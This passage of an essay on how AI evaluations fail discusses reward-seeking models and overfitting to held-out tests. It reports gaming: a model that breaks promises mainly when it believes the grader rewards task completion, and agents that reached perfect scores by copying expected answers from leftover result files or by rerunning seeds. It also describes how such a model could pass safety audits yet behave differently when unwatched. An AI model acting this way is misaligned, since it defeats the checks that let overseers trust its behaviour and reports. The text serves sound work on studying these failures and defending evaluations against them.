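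The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They left these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

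In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The measure was

gap = promises broken when the grader rewards completion − promises broken when it rewards honesty.

For an early checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. For a late checkpoint they were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points, so whether the model did what it had said it would do now depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted.

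*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on three versions of an open model, trained to favor the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the largest gap matched the party each version was trained to favor, which supports the method. But the o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the 78 points are not an estimate for released models.

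Reward-seeking weakens held-out tests because a new benchmark changes the questions but still has a grader. A model that works out what safety graders reward could do well on every jailbreak benchmark and on Petri, then behave differently when it believes nobody is grading. In terms of the earlier calculation, the tests would share an error, so their agreement would reveal little about it. More realistic tests may help. Anthropic describes an addition to Petri, called Dish, that can run audits with the real instructions and software a model is deployed with.

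This is probably a minor concern for the small models in the ten-failure study. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning, which was the main form of training in only two of the agents' 1,601 methods. It is a more serious concern for Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes. A model needs some idea of a grader before it can try to please one, but awareness doesn't show that the model was seeking reward.

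Chen and colleagues rejected training data that made a model more likely to show that it recognized a test. That check can miss a model that believes it is being tested and acts on that belief without mentioning it. Applying the two-copy method to the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint, before and after Sonnet 5's training, would be more informative. If the trained model behaved safely only when it believed that graders rewarded safety, much of the 65 percent might disappear outside an audit.

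## How a held-out test loses its value through repeated use

The agents in the ten-failure study never saw the questions in the benchmarks they optimized for, but they saw their scores and built on the methods that scored well. People do the same when they tune a method by hand. Every score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test, so someone who keeps the changes that raise the score also keeps some that help only on those questions. The final method therefore depends on the test even though nobody trained on it, and its score there is too high.

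### The best of 150 guesses

Suppose a team tries 150 methods on 200 yes-or-no questions, and every method is really just guessing, with a true accuracy of 50 percent. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of the 150 scores will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The team's best method therefore scores about 59 percent, which a single guessing method would reach less than 1 percent of the time.

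For N methods, the average inflation is at most √(2 ln N) standard errors, or 3.2 for 150 methods. It grows slowly with the number of tries and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

| Methods tried | Inflation with 200 questions | Inflation with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 150 | 9 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 14 points | 4 points |

Real methods all answer the same questions, and similar methods tend to get the same ones right, so their errors are correlated. An easy set of questions raises all their scores without helping any one of them win. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation from picking the winner is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of one half, the best of 150 scores is about 7 points too high instead of 9.

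Picking the model with the highest score on a reused test tends to inflate that score, because the choice favors lucky results. If the winner's true accuracy is 50 percent, it would score 50 percent on average on 200 new questions, so a fresh sample removes the inflation. New questions don't fix a wrong measure, such as a grader that overrates long answers.

Developers have used Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, to pick the best of many model versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. Getting new prompts from users every day doesn't prevent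 this, because the inflation comes from choosing which score to publish.

### Learning from the scores

A team can inflate its score much more by combining what it learns from each try. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attacker who submits random lists of answers, discards those that score below half, and takes the most common answer to each question among the rest. The remaining lists are right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and combining them adds up their advantages. With 150 lists and 200 questions, the combined list would score about 69 percent, compared with 59 percent for the best single list, but it would score 50 percent on new questions.

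An honest analyst can overfit to a held-out set by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63 percent accurate on the held-out examples, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new data.

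The theory of adaptive data analysis deals with this situation, in which earlier answers influence later questions. Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst works freely with the training data and asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
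3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training value. The analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The noise limits how much any single held-out example can affect the answers, so the analyst can't gradually learn the quirks of the set. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them count against the budget.

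The formal guarantee in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires nearly 6 million held-out examples for 150 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of one. If the team had fixed all 150 methods in advance, about 1,700 would have been enough. The researchers didn't intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder protects a leaderboard by showing the best score so far and updating it only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. With a margin of 5 points, the score can improve at most about 20 times, so competitors learn little however often they submit. The possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of that number. However, the Ladder guarantees only the best score and gives no estimate for the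 other submissions.

Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings for a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions. The rankings hardly changed, since little overfitting had occurred in the first place. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test only to see whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

That explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report several scores, because a submission can set a record in more ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, the attack produced a false winner (first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones) in 48.5 percent of trials. When the attacker also saw the task scores of every submission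 that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the rate was 95.2 percent. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### A new test for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers on ImageNet, mostly using the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test of 10,000 images. They collected the images from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and followed the original labeling instructions.

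Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test, but the ranking barely changed. The top model on the old test dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent and came third, while AlexNet, an early network, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 percent and stayed in 64th place. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If repeated use of the old test had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

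Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They had asked several people whether each image showed the object in its label. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the images that most people agreed on, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original test's level of agreement. Both new tests drew correctly labeled images from the same pool.

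So the old test was good for comparing classifiers but poor for predicting their accuracy on new photographs. The claim "method A beats method B" is therefore more reliable than the claim "method A is 83 percent accurate". But accuracy figures often matter more for safety, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will fail.

The study doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount. Its ranking was also unusually easy to reproduce, because the test was large and the models' accuracies ranged from 21 to 83 percent. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight language models on a small set of prompts and recalculated the ranking on random resamples of those prompts. The worst model kept its place in 99 percent of resamples, but the top two each kept theirs in only 68 percent, and the middle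 four in 27 to 48 percent. Alignment researchers usually want to know which of several good methods is best, and small tests are least reliable for that comparison.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. In each run they tried 30 settings and compared the one that scored best on validation data with the one that scored best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, choosing by test score gained nothing in 48 percent of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as everyone tuned on the test set.

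This is reassuring about modest tuning, but I don't think the inflation should be judged against ordinary variation between runs. That variation averages out over repeated runs, while the inflation always raises the score. Thirty settings is also a small search compared with the 1,601 methods in the ten-failure study. Fregonara and colleagues themselves warn that comparing a method tuned on the test with one tuned on validation data favors the first.

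### Agents with hundreds of tries

AI agents can search for much longer, though this doesn't always lead to overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, including one for reward models. The agents made up to several hundred attempts and got a validation score after each one. Scores on held-out data stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

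Their explanation is that good methods can be described briefly. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, and it roughly matched or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't contain much information about the quirks of a validation set. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score no matter what, 38 of 102 models did over 10 percent better on validation data than on held-out data. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce any of those 38 results from a short description, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64. A team could treat such a failure as a warning sign, and checking for it takes fairly little effort.

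The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples each. At that size, the researchers' formula guarantees that a score is accurate to within 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on how many improvements the agent has made. With 200 examples, the same formula guarantees accuracy only to within 12 to 23 points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report by Vansh Wahi on agents that rewrite prompts to raise a score, describes much smaller tests. An LLM judge rated the code in software directories, and its agreement with the reference labels fell from 80 percent on the 15 directories used for tuning to 51.9 percent on the full set of 54. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Overfitting probably explains much of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because engineers had scored only the first 15, and a model tuned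 to imitate them labeled the other 39.

In another case, agents scored 100 percent on 47 contract-analysis tasks by copying the expected answers from old result files they had found. With the files removed and no tools available, the score was 68.1 percent. Because this was a leak, it could have happened on the first try. Wahi noticed it because the agents had matched a faulty answer key that treated a full stop as a serious contract violation, which no honest analysis would have done. Wahi now plants impossible tasks like this one so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

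### What the remedies cost

The most reliable protection is a test set that the team uses only once, after it has made every choice. Kaggle does this by basing the final ranking on data that it kept out of the public leaderboard. In the competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the public scores used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used 8,400. The ten-failure study likewise used one benchmark to choose a method and a separate audit to test it.

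A sealed test uses up labeled examples that could have guided development, and it has to be large. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 1,500 questions. In Wahi's largest experiment, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tasks used for improvement and by 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the study's one defensible claim of generalization, but there were only 19 held-out tasks, so the held-out gain came from passing two more tasks. A team that opens a sealed test, dislikes the result and revises its method needs a new test.

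Limiting the number of queries, or the detail in each answer, has smaller drawbacks. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores. A query limit has to include resubmissions, since agents in both Anthropic studies used new random seeds or repeated submissions to get luckier scores. Reporting the average over several seeds also removes the benefit of picking a lucky seed, but five seeds take five times the training compute. Averaging doesn't remove luck in the choice of test questions, because every run is scored on the same ones.

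Researchers can also register their choices in advance, as Wang did before testing a predictor of judge exploitation on new judges. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) answers the objection that this is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Cheap experiments make it easier to keep changing prompts and settings until the result looks good, so fixing the metric and success threshold beforehand matters more. I find this convincing, but cheap experiments also make it easy to run the test first and register afterwards. A sealed test held by someone else would prevent that.

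*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration, and that researchers who have used it recommend it but report more stress and longer projects. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that records whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design before building it.

Recent counts of how many papers take any of these precautions are hard to find. Fregonara and colleagues list prominent projects that choose a model on the same data they use to report its performance, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa and the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library. One reason for this practice is that some benchmark organizers withhold the official test labels. The list shows that the practice is respectable, but not what share of papers follow it.

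It is easy for a team to report how many methods it tried. A score of 60 percent on 200 yes-or-no questions is good evidence of some ability if the team tested only one method, but if it was the best of 150, it is close to the top score that guessing would produce in as many tries. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. Publishing every score is more useful than publishing only the number of methods, because readers can also see how much the methods differed and whether the winner stood out.
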